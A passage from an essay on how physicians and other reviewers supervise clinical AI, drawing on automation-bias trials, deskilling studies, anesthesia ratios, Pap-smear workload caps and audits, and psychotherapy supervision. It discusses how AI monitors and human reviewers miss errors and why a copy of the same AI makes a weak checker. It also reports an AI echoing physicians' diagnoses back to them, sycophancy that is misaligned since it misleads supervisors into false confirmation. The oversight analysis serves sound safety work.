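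The doctors' first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. After statistical adjustment the difference was 17 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about −3 to +37, so the study doesn't establish that the display misled anyone. It does show that counting every shared error as deference would greatly overstate automation bias. A supervisor can't catch an error she would have made herself, and the doctors often reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the AI's suggestion.

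The assistant helped overall. After adjustment, the doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of assisted consultations and 62% of unassisted ones. But in the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant, perhaps because they had little to gain from it and could still be misled. That analysis was exploratory, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

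Evidence from real clinics is scarce. Only 2 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in one. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial with real patients, in which the researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This suggests that physicians weren't copying wholesale, but it is weaker evidence about whether they occasionally accepted a wrong assessment, since that would hardly change the notes as a whole.

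Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice from AI. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access either didn't get good answers from GPT-4 or didn't believe them. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the esophagus overrode correct AI advice, and got the diagnosis wrong, in 16% of cases. A supervisor who learned from the Pakistan trial to distrust every suggestion would make this mistake more often.

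### Whether experience, training or warnings protect anyone

Experience helps in most of the studies, though not always enough. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half of those mammograms wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found fuller protection. Nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

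People differ widely in how readily they defer to wrong advice, and averages hide this. In Gaube's experiment, each physician received wrong advice on two cases. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times, and another 28% rejected the advice both times. With only two cases per physician, chance accounts for some of this variation. Still, nothing the researchers measured about the physicians, including their years of experience, predicted who was susceptible. A hospital would therefore have to test potential supervisors of AI, because it could not identify good ones from their CVs.

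The evidence for training is weaker. The Pakistani physicians had taken a 20-hour course, and the errors still misled them. Sánchez notes that because everyone in the trial had taken the course, we can't tell whether untrained physicians would have done worse. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians who knew more about AI performed no better with it, and in one study they performed worse.

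A simple warning that the AI makes mistakes would presumably work by lowering trust, but lower trust doesn't reliably change what clinicians do. The radiologists in Gaube's experiment rated advice as worse when it carried an AI label, but were no less likely to follow it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 study mostly of nurses, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The researchers contrast this with an experiment on 223 dermatologists, who relied on AI advice much less. Specialists judging images in their own field may have found it easier to trust their own judgment.

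### A machine or a junior colleague

Clinical supervision already allows for supervisees who make mistakes. But if physicians defer to an AI more than they do to a resident, the existing rules for supervising people will be too loose for AI. Otherwise, automation bias is an ordinary weakness of supervision.

No experiment seems to have compared the two directly. Gaube's experiment comes closest. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The label did not significantly affect how often physicians got the diagnosis right, whether the advice was good or bad. So physicians may follow a machine about as readily as a senior specialist, but a supervisor isn't meant to treat her supervisee as one. The g-AMIE trial doesn't settle the question either, because its supervisors didn't know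 whether a person or the AI had interviewed the patient.

Supervisors may defer more to an AI than to a resident. An attending physician knows that a first-year resident is still learning and expects gaps. The resident may also hesitate, or admit when questioned that she skipped part of the physical exam. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong, and the supervisor may have read that it outscores physicians on medical exams. On the other hand, a physician might find it easier to overrule software than a colleague she has to keep working with. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving attending physicians the same flawed treatment plans and attributing half of them to a second-year resident and half to an AI.

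### What happens to the supervisor's own skill

A supervisor can catch only the errors she can still recognize. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* raised doubts about how long that skill lasts. Four endoscopy centers in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

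This was an observational study of 19 experienced doctors. Nobody assigned patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed over those months. Adjusting for known differences between the patients didn't remove the effect, but Sánchez considers the result an early signal that other studies need to confirm.

A Norwegian trial didn't confirm it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm.

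| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI had gone. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had it, but kept no clear benefit.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would matter for supervision, because a supervisor of AI works with it every day. The Norwegian result is also uncertain. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. And the AI hadn't improved their results, so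 they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

In both countries the doctors still did every examination themselves. A physician who spends her day approving an AI's drafts does much less of the underlying work and might lose more skill. The problem may be worse for doctors who train on cases that always arrive with a draft diagnosis, because they may never learn to make one alone. A before-and-after study would miss this, since their skill would not have declined.

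### Remedies and what they cost

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested an obvious defense against anchoring, which is to make the supervisor commit to her own answer before she sees the AI's. The trial involved 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources alone, 82% if they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first. The gap between 82% and 85% could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by about 9 points. Jackson and colleagues found one earlier study that compared the two orders, and it also favored seeing the AI's analysis first.

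These results are limited evidence against judging first because the trial wasn't designed to test supervision. The AI alone scored 87%, so any arrangement that made physicians follow it more closely was likely to raise their scores. A supervisor needs to know which order exposes more of the AI's mistakes, and an overall score doesn't measure that. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis, so committing to a good answer doesn't always stop a physician from giving it up.

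Judging first also added 92 seconds per case, about 15%, among physicians who followed the instructions. At 30 cases a day, that comes to 46 minutes.

Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians' diagnoses anchored the AI's. Physicians who answered first gave the AI their diagnoses along with the case, which it was supposed to analyze independently. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A supervisor who sees her guess come back from the AI may take it for confirmation. One seemingly simple fix is for the software to record the AI's answer before giving the AI hers. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* lists this among several safeguards that still need testing.

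Another option is to show advice only on request, which Gaube and colleagues thought might reduce over-reliance. The Pakistani physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, but its errors still misled them. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine, suggests why. People who asked for the AI's advice were more likely to follow it, right or wrong, than people who saw it automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy didn't improve.

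Showing the AI's uncertainty has a better rationale, since it could direct the supervisor's attention to the doubtful cases. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of it. In one, clinicians diagnosed better when they could see how certain the AI was, but did worse when the certainty shown was high, which may mean they stopped checking. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not less expert clinicians. Such a display depends on accurate confidence figures, because high confidence in a wrong answer steers the supervisor away from a case she needs to check.

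A hospital could also require the supervisor to give a reason before accepting or rejecting the AI's answer. Pan, Liu and Liu, in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (2026), recommend written justifications for higher-risk decisions, in text fields that discourage stock phrases, with mandatory pauses or a second reviewer where the stakes are highest. No one seems to have run a trial of requiring reasons. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such measures slow the work and that clinicians may start to ignore them, so they would use the most disruptive ones sparingly. But someone has to decide which cases are high-risk before the supervisor has reviewed them. If the AI decides, the safeguard has the same weakness as a limit on scope that relies on the AI's own diagnosis.

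## Supervision ratios, workload caps and audits

Supervisors spend more time on each case if they have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, or write down why they accept the AI's answer. They have that time only if their workload is limited. A supervision ratio limits how many supervisees or cases one supervisor may have at a time, and a workload cap limits how much work one person may do in a day. Neither ensures that supervisors use the time well, so some regulators also require audits, in which someone reviews a sample of finished work to estimate how often it is wrong.

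### What the limits count

| US rule | What it counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| California law on physician assistants | Assistants under one physician at any one time | 8 |
| Medicare payment for anesthesia | Operations one anesthesiologist directs at once | 4 |
| Federal rule on cervical smears | Slides one person examines in 24 hours | 100 |

The limit on assistants mainly keeps the physician reachable when an assistant has a question. The anesthesia limit exists so the doctor can get to the patient's side at dangerous moments. Only the limit on slides protects the time spent on each case.

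If a physician supervises four assistants who each see 20 patients a day, and she spends an hour a day reading the records, she has 45 seconds per patient. Adding four more assistants with the same caseload cuts that to about 22 seconds. Having the original four see 40 patients each does the same, but leaves the supervision ratio unchanged.

Until January 1, 2026, a California physician could supervise at most four physician assistants. The limit is now eight in all practice settings, according to the California Physician Assistant Board's *Insider* (2026). Previously, the state allowed eight only for in-home evaluations (Hanson Bridgett, *New California Law Will Allow Physicians to Supervise More Physician Assistants*, 2025). CAPA, the assistants' professional association, campaigned for the change and credits several months of work with lobbyists, legislators and their staff (*Important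 Announcement*). The legislature also stated in the law that it intends to study how the agreements between physicians and assistants work in practice, but this study will come after the increase.

Other states limit the number of nurse practitioners per physician or pharmacy technicians per pharmacist, and some set no number. North Carolina's medical board treats the number of supervisees as one of nine factors. Nobody seems to have shown that a physician can supervise eight assistants well but not nine, and these ratios look more like compromises between professions, employers and legislators than estimates of how many people one supervisor can oversee. A higher limit may still be right where patients can't find a clinician, but the reason would be the shortage of clinicians rather than a supervisor's capacity.

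### One anesthesiologist, four operating rooms

In many American operating rooms, a nurse anesthetist stays with the patient throughout while an anesthesiologist directs several rooms at once. Medicare pays the anesthesiologist for directing up to four concurrent cases. The conditions appear in PocketLaw's *Conditions for payment* and in Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, a guide from a Medicare contractor. For each patient, the anesthesiologist:

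1. examines and evaluates the patient beforehand;
2. prescribes the anesthesia plan;
3. takes part personally in the most demanding stages, including induction (putting the patient under) and emergence (waking the patient) where they apply;
4. makes sure that a qualified anesthetist does whatever she doesn't do herself;
5. monitors the anesthesia frequently;
6. stays physically present and available for emergencies;
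7. provides any care the patient needs afterwards.

The supervising physician must note in the patient's record that she did the examination, provided the aftercare and was there for the most demanding stages, according to FindLaw's *Conditions for payment* (2025).

These are conditions of payment, so they don't prohibit an anesthesiologist from overseeing a fifth room. But if she oversees more than four, her work counts as "medical supervision", which pays less. For up to four rooms, Medicare pays her half the solo rate for each case, according to a manual section on the American Society of Anesthesiologists' site. Directing four rooms therefore brings in about twice as much as doing one case alone, which gives a practice good reason to run at the limit.

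The third condition is hard to meet in four rooms if the patients need her at the same moment. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts*, calculated how often this would happen. They took a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital and marked the minutes in which each patient needed an anesthesiologist present, such as during induction, emergence, being turned face down, or a long spell of low oxygen or blood pressure. They assumed that any free anesthesiologist could help in any room, and counted a lapse whenever there would have been too few anesthesiologists for at least five minutes.

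At least one lapse in supervision would have occurred on 35% of days with one anesthesiologist for every two rooms, and on 99% of days with one for every three. Demand nearly always peaked at the start of the day, when many operations begin together. When everything before 8 a.m. and all staff breaks were excluded, the figure for three rooms fell to 14%. A hospital could therefore prevent most lapses by staggering its first operations, without changing the ratio.

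A lapse here may mean only that a patient waits for an anesthesiologist to become free, which takes about 22 minutes on average. The number of lapses also depends on what the researchers considered critical. Several of their colleagues thought that a physician doesn't need to be in the room when an experienced nurse anesthetist handles a straightforward induction.

Evidence on harm came later, in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022), which analyzed 578,815 major operations at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. For each operation, the researchers used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many cases the anesthesiologist was covering on average. They then matched patients on health, type of operation and hospital, and compared how many died within 30 days or had one of six kinds of major complication.

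| Operations covered at once | Patients who died or had a major complication | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% | Comparison group |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01–1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09–1.21) |

If the heavier workload caused the whole difference, covering three to four operations harmed about one extra patient in every 145, or roughly 460 of the 67,010 patients in that group.

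But hospitals did not assign workloads at random, and the differences are small enough that factors missing from the records could matter. A hospital might give one anesthesiologist four rooms on days when it is short of other staff too, which would make the ratio look more dangerous than it is. Or schedulers might reserve four-room assignments for patients who look healthier than their records suggest, which would hide some of the harm. The complications also include infections and bleeding, which often have little to do with anesthesia.

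The study is much better evidence than California has for its limit of eight assistants. But it doesn't show that four is the right limit, since the risk had already risen slightly between two and three, and Medicare had chosen four long before. Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist at the University of Michigan, where the study originated, says in the university's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that doctors should reserve four rooms for situations they think are safe. His own hospital rarely has one anesthesiologist cover four. Anesthesiologists also have a professional interest in lower ratios, which require more of them.

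### The cervical-smear laboratories

American rules on cervical smears combine a workload cap with audits and tests of the people who do the work. In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a technician called a cytotechnologist searches them under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. Most slides are normal, and an abnormal one may have only a few suspicious cells among many thousands. The work is tiring, and technicians can go a long time without finding anything, much like people who check the output of a good AI.

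In the 1980s some laboratories read Pap smears very fast, and some charged as little as $1 a smear to win orders for more expensive tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*. California law barred laboratories from asking a technician to read more than 75 slides a day. But many laboratories paid by the slide, and technicians could volunteer to read more, the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* reported. Medical experts told the paper that error rates could reach 20%. One woman's tests had gone to three laboratories before a fourth found the abnormality.

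A 1987 *Wall Street Journal* article brought the problem to national attention and led to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, according to *Past now present with* in CAP Today, the College of American Pathologists' magazine. *A Woman's Worry*, a 1993 piece in Reason magazine that opposed the law, says Congress was responding to several women's deaths from cervical cancer after high-volume laboratories had wrongly cleared their smears.

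The federal rule now limits each person to 100 slides in 24 hours, read over at least eight hours, which allows 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit applies to a technician's combined work at all laboratories, and it now covers volunteers too. Under the rule, 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a target. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), proposes standards with a stricter limit of 80 cervical slides, or six minutes each.

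Each technician also has a personal limit, which may be well below 100. Under the rule, as posted on OMB.report, a supervisor sets this limit based on the technician's results and reassesses it at least every six months. For example, if second reviews show that a technician misses abnormalities, the supervisor can cut her limit from 90 slides a day to 60. None of the other ratios or caps described here adjusts to the supervisee's performance.

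Those results come partly from an audit. Before the laboratory reports the cases that technicians call negative, someone with more experience must re-examine at least 10% of them. The sample must include randomly chosen cases and cases from women at higher risk. The re-examined slides count toward the reviewer's own daily limit, so the laboratory can't add them to a full day's work.

Suppose a technician calls 10,000 smears negative in a year and 50 of them are really abnormal. A random 10% audit sample would include about 5 of the 50, and a reviewer who notices 80% of errors would find 4. The other 46 women would still get a false all-clear. The audit is also a fairly imprecise measure of the technician. If a colleague missed twice as many, the audit would find about 8 of her errors in an average year, but in one year out of ten it would find 4 or fewer by chance.

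Choosing more cases from women at higher risk finds more errors for the same effort, but it makes the technician's error rate look worse than it is. The Illinois Administrative Code sensibly compromises by letting high-risk cases fill up to half of the required 10%, with the rest left for an ordinary sample. It applies the 10% to each technician separately and also has laboratories compare their readings with later biopsies.

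Federal rules also require a laboratory to re-examine a woman's negative smears from the previous five years when a new smear shows a serious abnormality. If the laboratory finds an error that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor.

Everyone who reads smears must also pass an annual proficiency test. The standard test has ten slides, a two-hour limit and a pass mark of 90%. Congress required testing in 1988, but it didn't begin nationwide until 2005. A pathologist interviewed by CAP Today recalled that the idea had seemed logical by analogy with other laboratory tests. With only ten slides, however, chance has a large effect on the result. If we ignore partial credit, a technician who classifies 80% of slides correctly has a 38% chance of passing on her first attempt, and one who classifies 90% correctly has a 26% chance of failing. The test also measures how she works when she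 knows she is being tested, and she may be much more careful then than in her routine work.

### What the smear rules achieved

Deaths from cervical cancer in the United States had been falling for decades before the rules took effect, and they kept falling afterward, although Reason had warned that the trend might soon reverse. Laboratories later adopted better ways of preparing slides, as well as tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. No study seems to have separated the effect of the cap or the audits from the earlier trend and these later improvements.

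Even perfect reading of Pap tests could have prevented only some deaths from invasive cervical cancer. In 1997, the American Cancer Society expected 4,900 such deaths, and the CDC noted that most would be among women who had never had a Pap test or had not had one in the past five years.

Opponents of the law argued that it could increase deaths by making tests more expensive. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA '88)* (1992) examined this claim using a simulation of the disease. A rough calculation shows why the claim was plausible. If stricter rules cut the share of abnormal smears that laboratories miss from 20% to 10%, each test would find 90% of disease instead of 80%. But if higher prices led one woman in nine to stop having the test, the total found would be the same as before. Rules on supervising AI could have a similar effect if they make a useful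 service too expensive for people who have no other care.

Automation also changed how slides count toward the cap. Some laboratories use machines that scan each slide and show the technician the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a slide counts as half if she looks only at those areas and finds nothing. If she sees something abnormal, she must examine the whole slide, which then counts as one and a half. A technician who never needed to examine a whole slide could therefore screen 200 slides a day, at 2.4 minutes each.

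Roberson (2012) told a federal advisory committee that the 100-slide limit predated automated screening, and asked for rules flexible enough for new technology. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told the same committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers alone was not enough. Counting half-slides at least ties the limit to how much work the technician does. But it assumes that the machine has selected the right areas, and a technician who sees only those areas can easily miss something the machine left out.

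### Seeded errors as a standing test

An annual examination can show that a reviewer is able to find errors, but not that she looks for them during routine work. Airports test baggage screeners during ordinary shifts with a method called threat image projection. The X-ray software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the software shows a message that the threat was artificial, and she checks the bag again without it. The software also notifies her if she misses it, and her managers get a continuous record of how many she finds.

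Besides testing a screener, regular artificial threats may keep her alert. She may work for years without seeing a real bomb, and people who almost never find anything tend to stop expecting to. But if the software keeps using the same pictures, she may learn to recognize those and do no better at spotting a device she has never seen.

A clinic could do this with AI drafts. The software would seed the physician's queue with old cases, each under an invented name and with a dose changed or an allergy deleted. It would also have to stop any seeded case she approved from reaching a pharmacy. At three minutes a case, she reviews 160 cases in eight hours. If 2% of them are seeded, she sees about 64 seeded cases in 20 working days. If she catches 48 of the 64, her true detection rate is probably between 63% and 84%. The test would take about 2% of her time.

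The share of seeded errors a reviewer catches also makes audits more accurate. Suppose she finds 5 real errors in 500 of the AI's cases, which suggests an error rate of 1%. If she catches only half of the seeded errors, she probably missed about 5 real ones as well, and the AI's error rate is closer to 2%. This correction works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the clinic seeds obvious mistakes, such as a tenfold overdose, it will overestimate both how many real errors its reviewers catch and how accurate the AI is.

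### Counting cases per reviewer-hour

A ratio of systems to supervisors would mean very little for AI. Eight physician assistants can see only so many patients in a day, whereas one AI system can see any number. A company could have 5,000 consultations a day under a single physician and report a ratio of one to one. The limit has to apply to cases per hour of a reviewer's time:

**reviewers needed = cases per day × share reviewed × minutes per case ÷ minutes each reviewer works**

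With 5,000 cases a day at three minutes each, full review takes 250 hours. If each reviewer works eight hours without a break, that requires 32 people. A 10% sample takes 25 hours and requires 4.

| Minutes per case | Reviewers for all 5,000 cases | Reviewers for a 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 4 |
| 4.8 (a smear technician at the federal cap) | 50 | 5 |
| 10 | 105 | 11 |

Reviewers take breaks during an eight-hour day. If they review for six hours, the figures for three-minute reviews rise to 42 and 5.

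The minutes allowed per case matter far more than the ratio, and a company will naturally prefer to allow few. A regulator could time careful physicians on a sample of real cases and then set a maximum, such as 20 cases per reviewer-hour. It could check compliance by comparing the number of sign-offs with the payroll. By ProPublica's figures, which Cigna disputes, the insurer's doctors denied about 3,000 claims an hour, fast enough that a regulator could see something was wrong without reading any of the claims.

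California's old limit on slides shows how a company might avoid such a rule. If a telehealth company pays physicians for each approval, many will work faster than they should, and some will work for several companies at once. The federal smear rule addresses the second problem by counting every slide a person reads, wherever she reads it. An AI rule would need a shared record of each reviewer's hours to do the same.

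A daily average can also hide the busiest part of the day, as it does in operating rooms. If 2,000 of the 5,000 patients use the service in the same two hours, reviewing all their cases in that time takes 50 people. With only 32, either patients wait or the reviewers hurry. Waiting until the afternoon is usually fine for a prescription renewal, but not for chest pain.

### When every supervisee is the same

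Copies of an AI system tend to make correlated errors, meaning that when one copy gets a case wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. They share the same underlying model and usually the same instructions. Their answers can vary a little from one run to the next, but if one copy misjudges a combination of drugs, the others probably will too. Nurse practitioners differ more in their weaknesses. One may be poor at reading heart rhythms, while another forgets to ask about pregnancy. When one nurse practitioner in a group of fifty makes a mistake, the other 49 would often have got the case right.

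Measuring the overall error rate is cheaper when an AI service runs one version everywhere. Illinois needs a separate 10% sample for each technician because technicians differ, but an auditor can pool all copies of the AI into one random sample. The size of that sample matters much more than the percentage of cases it covers. An auditor learns almost as much from 500 random cases out of 50,000 consultations as from 500 out of 5,000. The sample must cover all the places that use the system, though. If all 500 cases come from one clinic that records allergies unusually well, the auditor can't learn what the AI does where the records are poor.

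Correlated errors do the most harm in rare situations. Suppose an AI handles 5,000 cases a day, and one of those patients takes a dangerous combination of drugs, which the AI approves every time. Its error rate would be only 0.02%, which would look excellent in a report. A random 10% sample would include such a patient about once every ten days. If the reviewer notices the danger half the time, she will catch the first case after 20 days on average, when 19 other patients have already had the wrong treatment. There is a 21% chance that she will have caught none after 30 days. If fifty nurse practitioners had handled these cases instead, perhaps two or three would have had the same gap in their knowledge, and far fewer patients would have been at risk.

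The auditor should therefore spend much of her time on unusual and dangerous cases. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 daily cases are difficult and the AI gets 5% of them wrong, or 25. It gets 0.2% of the 4,500 routine cases wrong, or 9. With time for 500 reviews, she could divide them in several ways:

| Cases reviewed each day | Errors among the reviewed cases |
|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 3.4 |
| All 500 difficult cases | 25 |
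| 400 difficult and 100 routine cases | 20.2 |

Reviewing only the difficult cases exposes the most errors today, but it leaves no way to check whether the person or software that sorted the cases did so correctly. A sample of routine cases provides that check. If serious errors start to appear in it, the sorting is wrong. To estimate the overall error rate from a mixed sample, the auditor has to give more weight to each routine error, because she reviewed only 1 in 45 of the routine cases and 4 in 5 of the difficult ones.

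An update to the AI can introduce the same error into every clinic at once, so after each update the auditor should start a new sample and review a much larger share of cases for the first few days.

A company might prefer to hire fewer reviewers and have a second AI check the first. This could work well if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the first AI makes 100 errors and the checker catches 90, missing 10. A copy of the first AI might catch only 20 and miss 80. The copy would also agree with the first AI more often, which could make it look like the better checker. Testing the checker with planted errors might not expose this problem unless the planted errors included mistakes the first AI had made, because a copy may be good at spotting errors that the original would never make.

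Because an AI's errors are correlated, finding one is more useful. A supervisor who finds that a nurse practitioner has overlooked a drug interaction learns mostly about that nurse practitioner. If a reviewer finds the same error in an AI's work, the company can search every past consultation for the same combination of drugs and contact the patients. Cervical smear laboratories already search a woman's earlier slides after a serious finding, but the search after an AI error should cover every patient with a similar case.

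## Supervision in psychotherapy: reviewing work the supervisor did not see

A psychotherapy supervisor often knows only what the trainee therapist tells her about a session. Unless someone recorded the session, she can't review it the way an auditor who doubts a cervical smear result can re-examine the slide.

The supervisor and trainee usually meet every week to talk about the trainee's recent sessions. Suppose a client remarked that his family would manage fine without him. The trainee wasn't sure what he meant and went on to ask about his sleep. If she mentions this, her supervisor can have her phone the client that afternoon and ask about suicidal thoughts. The supervisor can also rehearse the question with her and discuss why she avoided it.

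A physician who signs off on a prescription decides whether it is acceptable. A therapist's supervisor is also trying to make the trainee better at the job, and may spend much of the meeting discussing the trainee herself. The supervisor has no draft to approve, since the session is over. Therapy usually continues for weeks, which leaves time to correct most mistakes, but the client who made that remark may come to harm before the next meeting.

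### What California requires

A graduate who wants to become a marriage and family therapist in California first works as an "associate". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Associate Marriage and Family Therapist and MFT Trainee Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) sets out the minimum requirements.

| Requirement | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Supervised experience before licensing | 3,000 hours, including 104 weeks with a supervision meeting |
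| Time spent counseling clients | 1,750 of the 3,000 hours |
| Supervision in each week and workplace | One hour alone or with one other supervisee, or two hours in a group |
| Extra supervision in a week with more than 10 hours of counseling at one workplace | The same amount again |

An associate who counsels clients for 25 hours in a week therefore needs two hours of individual supervision, or just under five minutes for each hour with a client. If all her supervision that week is in a group, she needs four hours. But a group can have eight members, so her share of the time may be only half an hour.

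In private practices and most companies, a supervisor may have at most six individual supervisees at a time, according to the board's *Important Answers to Frequently Asked Questions for Supervisors* (2026). Government agencies, schools, colleges and charities have no limit, and supervisees she meets only in groups don't count toward the six. If six associates each see clients for 25 hours a week, she is responsible for 150 hours of therapy, far more than she could listen to.

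She can learn about those hours in four main ways:

- The associate describes the session from memory.
- The supervisor reads the associate's notes, which are also the associate's own account.
- She listens to or watches a recording, if the client has consented in writing.
- She observes the session live. In a "bug-in-the-eye" arrangement, she sends written advice to a screen that only the therapist can see.

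California requires supervisors to monitor and evaluate an associate's diagnoses and treatment decisions, but lets them decide whether to use notes, recordings or observation, so a supervisor need never see the associate with a client. Supervision by telephone doesn't count toward a license, because the law requires the supervisor and associate to meet face to face, in person or by video.

### What trainees leave out

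In 1996, Ladany and colleagues asked trainees, mostly doctoral students in counseling and clinical psychology, what they had kept from their supervisors. More than 97% had withheld something, the Psychotherapy Bulletin reports. On average, they had withheld about eight things over 15 supervision sessions, according to Apostol, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision*. About 44% had hidden clinical mistakes, such as forgetting to follow up on a referral or doing an incomplete risk assessment.

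The 44% matters more for clients' safety than the 97%, which would include even a trainee who found her supervisor boring and didn't say so. Apostol and colleagues describe the 97% as the share of trainees who hid negative feelings about the supervisor, but other accounts apply it to withholding of any kind.

Later surveys also found that withholding was common. Mehr and colleagues found that about 84% of trainees withheld something. Cook, Welfare and Jones surveyed counselors who had graduated but were still working toward a license, and 95% had withheld something to some degree, but most had told their supervisors part of the story. No client-related matter was completely concealed by more than 5% of them.

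Besides staying silent, some supervisees tell their supervisor what he or she wants to hear. In another 1996 study, by Yourman and Farber, 47% of supervisees admitted to doing this at moderate to high frequency.

Apostol and colleagues reviewed eight qualitative studies and found that supervisees judged how a supervisor was likely to react, and held back when openness felt unsafe or pointless. California's rules add to the risk of speaking up, because the person to whom an associate must admit her mistakes can also delay her career. Her supervisor signs her weekly log, and without the signature she can lose hours she needs for her license. A supervisor who doubts the hours can stop signing for new ones after giving a week's written notice.

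These surveys count only what trainees knew they were hiding. A trainee who heard nothing worrying in the client's remark about his family won't know to raise it with her supervisor, however warm their relationship is.

Even so, a trainee's account can be more useful than a small sample of recordings. Suppose a trainee makes 20 mistakes in a year, recognizes 10 and tells her supervisor about 6. A supervisor who instead listened to a random 10% of sessions would hear 2 on average. The trainee's account covers more because she knows which sessions worried her. But recordings can expose some of the 10 mistakes she did not recognize, so a supervisor has good reason to use both.

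### Whether clients do better

If supervision protects clients, one might expect the clients of well-supervised trainees to recover better. Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) tested part of this idea with five years of records from a private nonprofit mental health center, covering 6,521 clients, their 175 trainee therapists and the therapists' 23 supervisors. Clients had filled in a standard questionnaire about their symptoms and functioning. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in clients' results was associated with the supervisor, allowing for each supervisor having several therapists and each therapist many clients.

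An earlier analysis found that supervisors explained less than 1% of the variance in psychotherapy outcomes. *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice* (Whipple, Hoyt and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis with 3,030 clients, 80 therapists and 39 supervisors, and again found less than 1%.

The square root of a share of variance gives the size of the effect in standard deviations. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so a supervisor one standard deviation better than average would improve a client's result by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move a typical client from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

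The study could not test whether supervision helps clients, because every trainee had a supervisor and the researchers could only compare supervisors with one another. Differences between supervisors would have explained none of the variance if all 23 had helped their trainees' clients by the same large amount, or if none had helped at all. A symptom questionnaire is also a poor way to detect rare disasters, since a supervisor who prevents one suicide in a thousand clients hardly changes the average score.

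The finding does weaken the case for relying on the choice of supervisor. Supervisors' experience and reputation made little difference to how their trainees' clients felt.

Trials that compare supervision with no supervision come closer to the main question. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) covers 32 studies and combines the results of the 13 that could be combined. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers favor supervision. "Alliance" means the working relationship between therapist and client.

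| Outcome | All comparisons | Against passive controls, such as no supervision | Against another active condition, usually a different form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's competence | 0.47 | 0.95* | 0.12 |
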